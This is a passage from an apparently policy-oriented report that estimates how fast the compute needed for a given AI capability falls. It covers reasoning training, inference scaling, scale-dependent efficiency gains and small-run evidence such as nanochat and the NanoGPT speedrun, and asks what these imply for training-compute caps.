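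### Laboratories that differ at the same date

A more fundamental objection applies to the scaling law fitted in Ho et al., which treats all laboratories' methods as equally good in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use knowing how good their methods are.

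The resulting error can be in either direction. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and understates progress. If better methods let a laboratory succeed with less data, the fit overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, the fit estimated true progress of 45% a year as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

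Whitfill found a reason to suspect that the fit in Ho et al. overstates the rate of progress. Experiments that hold methods fixed put the exponent on data, β, at around 0.37, while the fit gives about 0.04. With such a low exponent, the fit attributes too little improvement to extra data and too much to the passage of time. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that it overstates the rate by a factor of about nine.

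The effect would be large because the rate is an exponent. If the correction applied to the whole estimate, a factor of 3 a year would shrink to about 1.13. A developer with a hundredth of the original compute would then wait about 38 years to reach the same capability, instead of 4.2. Whitfill cautions that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho et al. attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data, though Ho calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper.

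Two studies partly correct for differences between laboratories. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures the effect of compute within single model families, so those differences can't distort that step, and it still finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 a year. Mertens and colleagues correct for the differences directly, by giving each major developer its own efficiency term. The remaining progress, shared across the field, is a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of their three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 19 months apart, so this is a factor of roughly 3.5 a year.

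That figure is uncertain. In their main regression, all of the shared gain appears between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. When they include only the ten major developers, the gain over the full span shrinks to about 2.2-fold and is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. They also estimate large differences between laboratories, with Microsoft getting about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much.

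Shared progress and company-specific techniques contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a modest score. Because the two contributions multiply, an outside developer with access only to the shared progress would have seen a fall of around sevenfold.

### Tests that flatter newer models

Developers may tune models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data. Either would make newer models that use less compute look more capable than they are. Scher's index is also biased towards recent models because it includes tests of using software tools, which hardly anyone trained for in 2023.

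*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for tuning by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which leading laboratories publish results with ten on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the published set, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. At the paper's value of k, 0.12 units is the gain from doubling compute. If only the newer models had that advantage, correcting for it could halve an estimate of g based on a single year, though it would matter less over several years. Ho thinks tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, because models do generalise to some extent.

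### Missing compute figures

The data omit many closed models or include them with only a guess at their compute. These gaps could make Scher's lines too steep or not steep enough. OpenAI's o1 plausibly reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had no good estimate of its compute. Including it would have started the line for that level lower and made it less steep. On other lines, a missing closed model might have used the least compute at the end of the line, and including it would have made the line steeper. Mertens and colleagues used rough outside estimates for the large closed models, and reached similar conclusions when they repeated their analysis without those models.

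Most of the data also omits compute spent after pre-training. Scher thinks this compute was under a tenth of the total for the vast majority of his models, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. The omission matters more for models with extensive reasoning training, which the next section covers.

Nearly all these estimates, and the waiting-time formula, assume g is the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this as a weakness in the current data and calls for estimates at several scales. Algorithmic efficiency rose an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* can account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales.

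### A forecast due in September 2026

In the discussion under Scher's post, he and a reader who had criticised his method made forecasts that can be used to test these numbers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher predicted that a year later, the least compute needed to train a model that scores 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a 20-fold fall. The reader forecast about 3 × 10^23, roughly a 13-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. He added that this measure would probably overstate what he considered true catch-up progress.

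The forecast's date has passed, but nobody appears to have published the result. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page collecting the group's work on the subject, lists no estimate of the rate newer than Ho's from February. Scher expected the index's mix of tests to change, so settling the forecast would require the same version of the index, as well as a reliable compute figure for what might be an obscure small model.

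A result would have done little to show which forecaster was right, because Scher's 80% interval, from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24, contains all of the reader's. It would have been a better test of the low estimates. At g = 3, the model needing the least compute would still have used about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, which is above the top of the reader's interval. The two forecasters disagreed about the method, but both expected compute to fall much faster on this index than the best-known historical estimate implies.

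### The range to carry forward

A reasonable central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, with an outer range of 2 to 50. The long historical record and time horizons support the low end of the central range, as does, more weakly, the study that separates developers. The high end comes from direct measurements of catch-up and from Ho's judgement. Figures well above 10 depend on a few models or on a regression that can't separate compute from methods. The factor could be below 2 if Whitfill's correction applies in full, or for capabilities that behave like the four stable benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' paper.

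Direct measurements of catch-up come closest to what a government needs to know, which is a reason to favour the upper half of the central range. But they partly reflect gains from using stronger models and from techniques that leading companies keep secret. For outsiders who have neither, a threefold fall per year is the safer starting point. A developer with a hundredth of the original compute would wait 2 to 4.2 years to reach the same capability at rates in the central range, and 1.2 to 6.6 years at rates in the outer range.

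## Gains from reasoning training and longer running time

Two developers can use the same amount of training compute and get very different models, depending on the stage at which they use it. According to a critique of compute-based policy by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of all training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. The total was then a reasonable guide to capability. Since late 2024, developers have made large gains from a later stage of training that at first added less than a tenth to the total. They have also made gains from computation after training ends, which a cap on training compute doesn't limit.

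### How the two methods work

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of copying examples. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as solving an equation or writing a program that must pass tests. The model writes several attempts, each with its working. The computer scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the kind of working in the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a competition mathematics exam when this training began and 71% after 8,000 rounds. Epoch AI estimates that those rounds took a fifth as much compute as the model's pre-training.

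Inference scaling means letting the finished model compute for longer on each problem, either by writing out longer reasoning or by making many separate attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% chance of success on each try has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Repeated attempts only help if someone can tell which one succeeded, which is easier with a proof or a program than with an essay.

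The two methods usually go together, because reasoning training teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of working.

A count of training compute may leave out some of the other compute a developer uses. Developers use models to write training text, grade other models' answers, or act as teachers in distillation. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic text took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Tools such as a web browser or coding environment also make a finished model more capable without further training.

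### The size of the gain

OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, probably started from the company's earlier GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 at its highest setting scored 77%. On hard competition mathematics, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and argues that using the same amount for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

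Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, converts such jumps into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate the compute needed to match o1's score. Dividing that by GPT-4o's training compute gave a gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Across three tests and several pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

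Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of this gain to reasoning training and half to longer running, based on a comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. This probably overstates training's share, because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplied that by a further 10 to 20.

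The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at working out where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks consist of closed questions with checkable answers, so an average across them probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

A one-off tenfold gain cancels the delay from a tenfold cut in the limit, which is 2.1 years at an efficiency factor of 3 or one year at a factor of 10. This reduction doesn't apply to every wait in the earlier sections. Scher's estimate of catch-up progress, for example, already includes reasoning models. The slower historical estimate from Ho et al. uses data that end in 2023, so the gain does shorten the waits based on it.

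### Smaller training runs at the frontier, for a while

GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the saving with round numbers. A developer using older methods might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training (everything after pre-training). With reasoning techniques, it could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but that would have taken more time and experiments than competitive pressure allowed.

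In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4's compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a cap of 10^26 would have allowed most of these models.

This saving could not keep growing, because it depended on reasoning training using little compute. Epoch AI reported that compute for this stage was rising tenfold every three to five months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute and rises tenfold every four months, it equals pre-training after eight months. The next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

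The available evidence on the 2026 models fits that forecast but doesn't confirm it. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same GPT-4o base. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had its own pre-training run from about January to July, according to *GPT 6*, an unofficial page that tracks the model. OpenAI has not published the model's compute. In a forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, one commentator estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 operations for a large 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly GPT-5.5. That is less than half of what the earlier growth trend would imply for the end of 2026, but it is still 13 times a cap of 10^26, so the frontier seems to have moved back well above the cap.

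### Whether an outside developer can do the same

The best case for outsiders is Cursor, which sells a programming tool. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, continued its pre-training on code, and then applied reinforcement learning to realistic programming tasks. The next version, Composer 2.5, used the same base with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. According to the newsletter *Model Drop*, it scored 79.8% on a test of software fixes in several programming languages, compared with 80.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for GPT-5.5. On a test of command-line work, it matched Opus 4.7 but trailed GPT-5.5 by 13 points.

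So a company that had never pre-trained a frontier model came close to the leaders in one valuable field. But it needed a trillion-parameter base that someone else had built and given away, and a lot of further training. Cursor's vice president said that only about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from the base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, so Cursor used about three times as much compute as had gone into the base. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced that the company has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. SpaceXAI owns one of the world's largest AI data centres. Evidently Cursor doesn't expect reasoning training on a borrowed base to be enough.

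Controlled experiments also suggest that a weak base model limits the gain from reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They chose chess because a computer can check every move and because small models need little enough compute to repeat the whole process many times. The lower a model's loss after pre-training, the better it played after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster. The researchers found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. Cursor found that loss on code predicted later rewards in a 30-billion-parameter model.

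The best way to divide compute between training stages also depended on the total available. For the smallest chess model that Shen and colleagues tested this way, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that the best share rises and then falls. In both papers, the best split gives most of the compute to pre-training, and the second finds that at small budgets, training on worked examples works better than reinforcement learning. An outsider with little compute therefore can't skip pre-training and make up for it in later stages.

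It is less clear whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable. In the chess experiments, it greatly raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first try but, for the larger models, barely changed the chance of solving it within 16 tries. This suggests that the larger models could already solve many of the puzzles occasionally. On hard puzzles, however, training brought out correct moves to which the model had previously assigned almost no probability, and it also made some wrong moves more likely. Cursor saw both first-try and repeated-try performance improve. If training mostly improves reliability, an outsider can use it to make a base model's rare successes regular but can't get far beyond what the base model could already do.

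### Paying at every use

Running a model for longer needs no new training, so it is the more direct way around a training cap. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that multiplying running compute by 10 improves performance about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 10^0.7, or about 5. MIRI has proposed capping training at 10^24 operations. By Ord's rule, a model trained at that cap and run for 10,000 times longer would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27.

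The rule holds only while the model can use the extra time. Many techniques reach a plateau that further running cannot exceed, and developers need considerable research to raise it. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without its performance levelling off, but an outsider with a weaker model and fewer researchers may not manage that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that longer running can let smaller models outperform larger ones on hard reasoning problems, but that the result depends on the task and on how the model searches for and checks answers.

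The longer a model's answers are, the fewer a developer can produce with a given amount of compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, as in the scaling law above, and each token the model later generates takes about 2 × N. Running the model has therefore used as much compute as training it once it has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10^25 training operations, this happens after 5 × 10^13 tokens. That is 50 billion answers at 1,000 tokens each, 2.5 billion at 20,000 tokens, or 5 million at 10 million tokens.

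Answering one question with ten million tokens takes 2 × 10^18 operations, or less than six hours on a single H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed, and costs about $13 at March 2026 rental prices. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users could not do this for every question, but a group that wanted answers to a few hundred hard questions could easily pay for them. Inference scaling therefore weakens a cap meant to keep a dangerous capability away from small groups more than it weakens one meant to protect a commercial lead. It is also harder to monitor, because a developer can spread the work over many sites.

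Planning to make repeated attempts at each problem also changes which model a developer should train. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out the best use of a training budget in this case. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so the developer can make more attempts. Across eight simple tasks, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more data than usual. The models they trained all had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result for large models is an extrapolation. If it holds, a developer under a training cap would benefit from building a small model and running it many times.

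Researchers disagree about how long running costs will stay high. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares published charts and estimates that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from running a model 100 times longer. If so, most future gains will have to come from spending more on each use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are thin and that better training methods have already improved the returns from reinforcement learning. It also estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, one model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025, while another needed about 5 million that December. The cost fell about threefold over those eight months, after allowing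 for the newer model's higher price per token. Some of that saving came from distillation, so outsiders without access to stronger models might see a slower fall.

### A model just under the limit

Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations. Developer A exceeds it by using 1.1 × 10^26 operations for pre-training, and its model answers questions directly. Developer B uses 8.5 × 10^25 for pre-training and a tenth as much for reasoning training, about 9.4 × 10^25 in total, so it is within the limit even if the rule counts both stages.

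On problems where reasoning brings a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, B's model performs as if its pre-training compute were 8.5 × 10^26, nearly eight times A's. If B lacks the compute for long running times and keeps only half the gain on a logarithmic scale (a factor of about 3.2), its model still performs like one with 2.7 × 10^26. On a task that reasoning doesn't help, such as placing photographs, B's model is slightly behind A's.

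A can regain its lead by giving its own model the same training and running time, and a government project would certainly do so. The leading companies have used these methods too. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best models' yearly gains on its capability index nearly doubled after April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. B's advantage is over models that don't reason, including those the government may have had in mind when it chose the limit.

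Developers can also use running compute to improve training. They can run a model at length on many problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to produce them directly. Ord describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way, by searching ahead from each position and then learning to predict the moves the search had favoured. The computation used to generate such data counts towards the training total under the EU's rules but did not under the revoked American order, so the same model could exceed a given threshold under the first and not the second.

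Epoch AI's critique and Heim and Koessler's paper both keep training compute as a filter, so a misplaced threshold leads to some wasted or missed inspections. If the threshold instead excludes developers, the same error changes who may build which models. A government that set a limit of 10^26 FLOP before reasoning models arrived would have had to lower it to about 10^25 to keep restricting the same capabilities on problems with checkable answers. On tasks that reasoning doesn't help, that tenfold cut would shut out developers whose models had become no more capable.

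## Whether small training budgets get the same gains

The waiting times given so far mostly use one efficiency factor, g, for developers of every size, but most estimates of g come from large models. If better methods help most in very large training runs, a limit that keeps outsiders to small runs lasts longer than those waiting times suggest.

### How a gain can grow with the size of the run

Some improvements give the same compute-equivalent gain whatever the size of the training run. For example, a change that halves the compute needed for a run of 10^18 operations may also halve it for a run of 10^24. Other improvements are scale-dependent, meaning the gain varies with the size of the run.

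Take two methods whose scaling curves have different slopes. With the old method, the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^−0.06, where C is training compute. With the new method, it falls in proportion to C^−0.08. Suppose the two do equally well at 10^15 operations, and let c be the new method's compute as a multiple of 10^15. To match it, the old method needs c^(0.08/0.06), or c^(4/3), so the gain is

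G = c^(4/3) / c = c^(1/3).

| Operations with the new method | Operations the old method needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^15 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 10^19 | 10 |
| 10^21 | 10^23 | 100 |
| 10^24 | 10^27 | 1,000 |

Every row uses the same method. A developer who adopts it at 10^18 operations and stays at that size gets a tenfold gain once, while one whose runs keep growing gets a larger gain every year without inventing anything. Below 10^15 operations, the new method is worse than the old one.

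An outside developer with a training budget of B operations can match a model trained with C operations once the efficiency gain available at B reaches C/B. Gains that other developers measure in larger runs don't count towards that threshold.

### Where the past gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and six colleagues, mostly at MIT, tried to trace the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho et al. had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablation experiments, which replace one part of a modern model with its predecessor and measure how much more compute training then takes. They ran these on a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind today's language models and relates each token to all the earlier ones at once.

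Most of the gains were small. Changing where the model rescales its internal values improved efficiency by 87%, a newer way of encoding word order by 44%, and a newer activation function by 17%. Newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate made less than 5% difference. Four changes that should have multiplied to a 3.55-fold gain gave only 1.33-fold together, probably because the older parts had worked well with one another.

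The researchers then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. At a loss that all the small models could reach, a modern Transformer with every improvement they tested was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. The Transformer's curve was steeper, as in the example above, and later changes to the Transformer barely altered the slope.

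They found one other large scale-dependent improvement, in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. They calculate that it raised efficiency 3.7-fold at the 2023 frontier, which they put at about 10^22 operations. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. The two methods give nearly the same division for runs of the size Kaplan's team tested, but the difference widens as runs grow.

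Extrapolated to that frontier, the improvements together give a 3,360-fold gain. Scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. That makes their contribution a factor of about 1,270, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. At 10^16 operations, the total gain is only about 20-fold. For comparison with gains at small scales, the paper puts hardware progress at about 32-fold over ten years.

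These figures come from the paper's 11 November 2026 version. Commentary from 2025 and 2026 uses an earlier version, in which the Transformer's gain rose from 6.3 to 26 and the total reached 6,930 by 2023. The revision doesn't change the argument, but it widens the gap with Ho et al.'s estimate, which is now about 6.5 times the paper's total.

### Two rates of progress for the same models

If gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method the researcher uses for comparison. Suppose developers train larger and larger Transformers of one fixed design that includes mixture-of-experts, which divides a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant relative to an ordinary Transformer, because the paper treats mixture-of-experts as a twofold gain at every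 size.

The 63% comes entirely from larger runs. In the paper, frontier compute grows 4.2-fold a year, so the gain over LSTMs rises roughly as the cube root of compute, like the gain in the worked example.

Whether efficiency gains weaken a compute limit depends on how much they improve on the method that produced the model the government wants to keep out of reach. Today's frontier models are already Transformers, and their developers know the Chinchilla result, so an outsider can't catch up by adopting either one. It needs later improvements, which are much less well documented.

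Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the same criticism of Ho et al. in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He argues that their method counts growing gains from the one-time switch to Transformers as new progress in later years. A reader replied that Ho et al. had data on models of many sizes and dates, so their fit should in principle separate the effects of better methods from those of larger runs. The reader conceded, however, that size and date rose together so closely that the results are very noisy.

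Measuring catch-up directly avoids this problem, because a developer who kept using the same method would need the same compute to reach a given score every year.

### Progress at a fixed budget

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the earlier version's figures to estimate how fast efficiency would have risen if training runs had stayed small. With frontier runs growing as they did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If every run had been held at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. That lowers the yearly efficiency factor from about 3.3 to 1.9, so a developer with a hundredth of the original compute would wait 7.2 years instead of 3.9 to match the original result.

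Even the slower rate is hard to project forward. Most of the 155-fold gain came from a single change, the switch to the Transformer, so the annual rate depends largely on the start and end dates chosen. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets a factor of 1.58 a year. At that rate, the developer waits about ten years.

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer, come to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3-fold for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold for five smaller changes combined, and 2-fold for techniques that Gundlach's team didn't study. At 30% a year, the developer with a hundredth of the compute would wait more than 17 years for efficiency gains to make up the difference. Byrnes has never trained a language model and presents his estimate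 as a rough impression. He counts better data, reasoning training and methods for handling long texts separately, though an outside developer could use all of them.

Mixture-of-experts may also favour large runs more than the paper assumes. Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain over ordinary Transformers at 10^22 operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If the studies are right, one of the main advances since the Transformer and Chinchilla has also helped large developers most.

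There is less evidence about the other recent advances. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably works better at larger scales, since a model that almost never solves a problem produces few successes to reinforce. The chess experiments in the previous section fit this view, because models with lower loss after pre-training gained more from reinforcement learning. Data filtering may work better at smaller scales. Forethought cites a paper which found that removing poor text helps small runs, but that filtering nothing is best with enough compute.

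### Methods that hurt small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues classed individual inventions as compute-dependent if they help mainly in large training runs, and compute-independent if they help at any size. From published results, they estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for the Transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain for mixture-of-experts, both of which they classed as compute-dependent. Layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, which are compute-independent, each gave a gain of about 1.7-fold.

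They then trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, which saves computation by relating each token to only some of the earlier ones, roughly halved the smaller model's efficiency but barely affected the larger one's. Multi-query attention, designed to make trained models cheaper to run, cut efficiency by a third in the smaller model and by 7% in the larger one.

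The gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods also varied with model size. Three of these methods together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model but only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one, so some improvements may help small developers more than large ones. But the models differed in size by only a factor of about two, and every run stopped after 50,000 steps, well short of full training. A trend over such a small range is weak evidence about runs a million times larger.

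Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions would slow progress but couldn't stop it, because compute-independent improvements would continue. Josephson, a coauthor, puts more weight on compute-dependent advances in his account of the study, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He estimates that they make up perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

Scale dependence also affects who can discover a new method. A researcher who tested sparse attention only on the smaller model would have rejected it. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might automate AI research, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though the world can do fewer runs at frontier scale as that scale grows. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most independent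 researchers can get. But outsiders don't need to discover a method themselves if they can read about one that someone else has already tested at scale.

### How far the evidence stretches

The case for scale dependence depends heavily on one extrapolation. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. Small errors in the slopes become very large over that range. The current version's sensitivity analysis gives a total between 485 and 35,860, or between 17 and 2.16 million on its widest range. The LSTM's curve is also uncertain because researchers have spent far less effort learning how to scale LSTMs than Transformers, so better settings might have narrowed the gap between them.

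The paper also leaves out much of what developers now do to improve models. It includes no experiments on training data or post-training. One reader of Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the paper doesn't test, including an optimiser called Muon that might alone give about a twofold gain. Gundlach replied that the paper was meant to explain progress only up to 2023, and that he considers several of the later techniques important.

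Ho agrees that scale dependence explains a good deal of the measured progress, including progress that his earlier work had attributed to a steady flow of inventions. He also doubts that DeepSeek-V3 was a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, as six years of tenfold annual gains would imply, because the two models' designs aren't that different. But he still estimates gains of about tenfold a year. In the year before he wrote, models had improved a lot without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

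### GPT-2 for $73

One well-documented case seems to show rapid progress on a very small budget. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has since written nanochat, a short open-source program for training small language models. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and took a week on 32 of Google's AI chips. A model trained with nanochat gets a higher average score than GPT-2 across 22 tests after three hours on one server with eight H100s, for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

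Much of that fall came from cheaper and better-used chips. Byrnes suggests a rough split: 6-fold from hardware prices, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from fitting the program to the chips, and 8-fold from better data. Only the learning methods and data reduce the number of operations, and together they give a 40-fold gain, or about 1.7-fold a year. Learning methods alone give about 1.26-fold a year.

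The operations can also be estimated directly. Gundlach takes GPT-2's training to have covered about 100 billion tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 9 × 10^20 operations. Eight H100s running for three hours at 40% of peak speed perform about 3.5 × 10^19. GPT-2's training therefore took about 26 times as many operations, which implies an efficiency gain of a factor of 1.6 a year. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many times GPT-2 passed through its data, and Gundlach thinks the estimate of its compute could be wrong by a factor of three either way, which gives a range of 1.4 to 1.9 a year.

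nanochat therefore fits the claim that methods improve more slowly at small scale, despite the 600-fold fall in cost. The full factor of 2.5 still matters to a developer whose only barrier is money. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the original budget waits five years. Under a cap on operations, at 1.6 a year, it waits nearly ten.

### A race to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives a more detailed record of progress at this scale. Contestants race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss on a fixed body of text, using eight H100s. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. According to Gundlach, nearly all of the improvement came from using fewer operations.

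That is more than sixfold a year, far above any other estimate at this scale, but much of the gain came from contestants updating an old design with techniques that researchers had developed over several years. METR classified the records with the help of an AI model and attributed a 6.7-fold gain to ideas imported directly from elsewhere, 3-fold to adapted ideas, and 1.6-fold to ideas invented in the competition. Over 22 months, the gain from invented ideas works out to about 30% a year.

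Progress was also uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record training time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months.

Gundlach counts the whole improvement as progress since GPT-2's release in 2019, which gives a factor of 1.6 a year with data held constant. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the factor to 2.2. He also found that the experiments in his team's paper predict a 2.85-fold gain at this scale from 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77-fold. Contestants may have tuned their programs too closely to this one task, but Gundlach thinks the paper probably missed some innovations too.

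The speedrun's gains show little sign of depending on model size. They were about the same in a second competition with a model nearly three times as large, and in a test with 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly greater in the smallest model. At least one invention from the speedrun, Muon, also worked at far larger scale, and the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Other tricks don't transfer to larger models. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) reports that many ideas tested on small models also work on larger ones, but that settings tuned at small scale may not.

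The training runs cost a few dollars at most, but finding improvements costs much more. METR (2026) estimates in a later note that each further 1% gain takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. At that rate, another threefold gain would cost about $280,000. A small company could afford that, and in an open competition everyone else would get the result for free.

### From 10^18 operations to 10^24

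The table lists the yearly factors for small runs and how long a developer with a hundredth of the original compute would have to wait at each rate.

| Evidence | Operations | Factor a year | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2012–2023 | 10^16 | 1.3 | 17 |
| Forethought, 2017–2025 | 10^18 | 1.9 | 7.2 |
| Gundlach, speedrun, same data | About 10^18 | 1.6 | 9.8 |
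| Gundlach, speedrun, with better data | About 10^18 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| nanochat, fall in operations only | About 10^19 to 10^21 | 1.6 | 9.8 |

Hardly any outside developer would be limited to budgets this small. A single H100 performs 10^18 operations in about 42 minutes. The eight-chip server described earlier performs 10^23 in a year, which is more than the paper's 2023 frontier, and MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 is nearly 80 times that frontier. The frontier is a trend through notable models and lies far below the largest runs, such as Gemini Ultra's, but the researchers calculated their 3,360-fold gain at that level. A developer training with 10^24 operations can therefore get most of the scale-dependent gains they describe.

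Actual models also show large gains near the cap. Alibaba's elevenfold compute saving between two of its Qwen models, described earlier, came in a run small enough to be legal under MIRI's cap, though some of the gain may have come from training on stronger models' outputs. For runs of 10^24 FLOP, it is still reasonable to start by assuming that efficiency triples each year, or doubles for a more cautious estimate.

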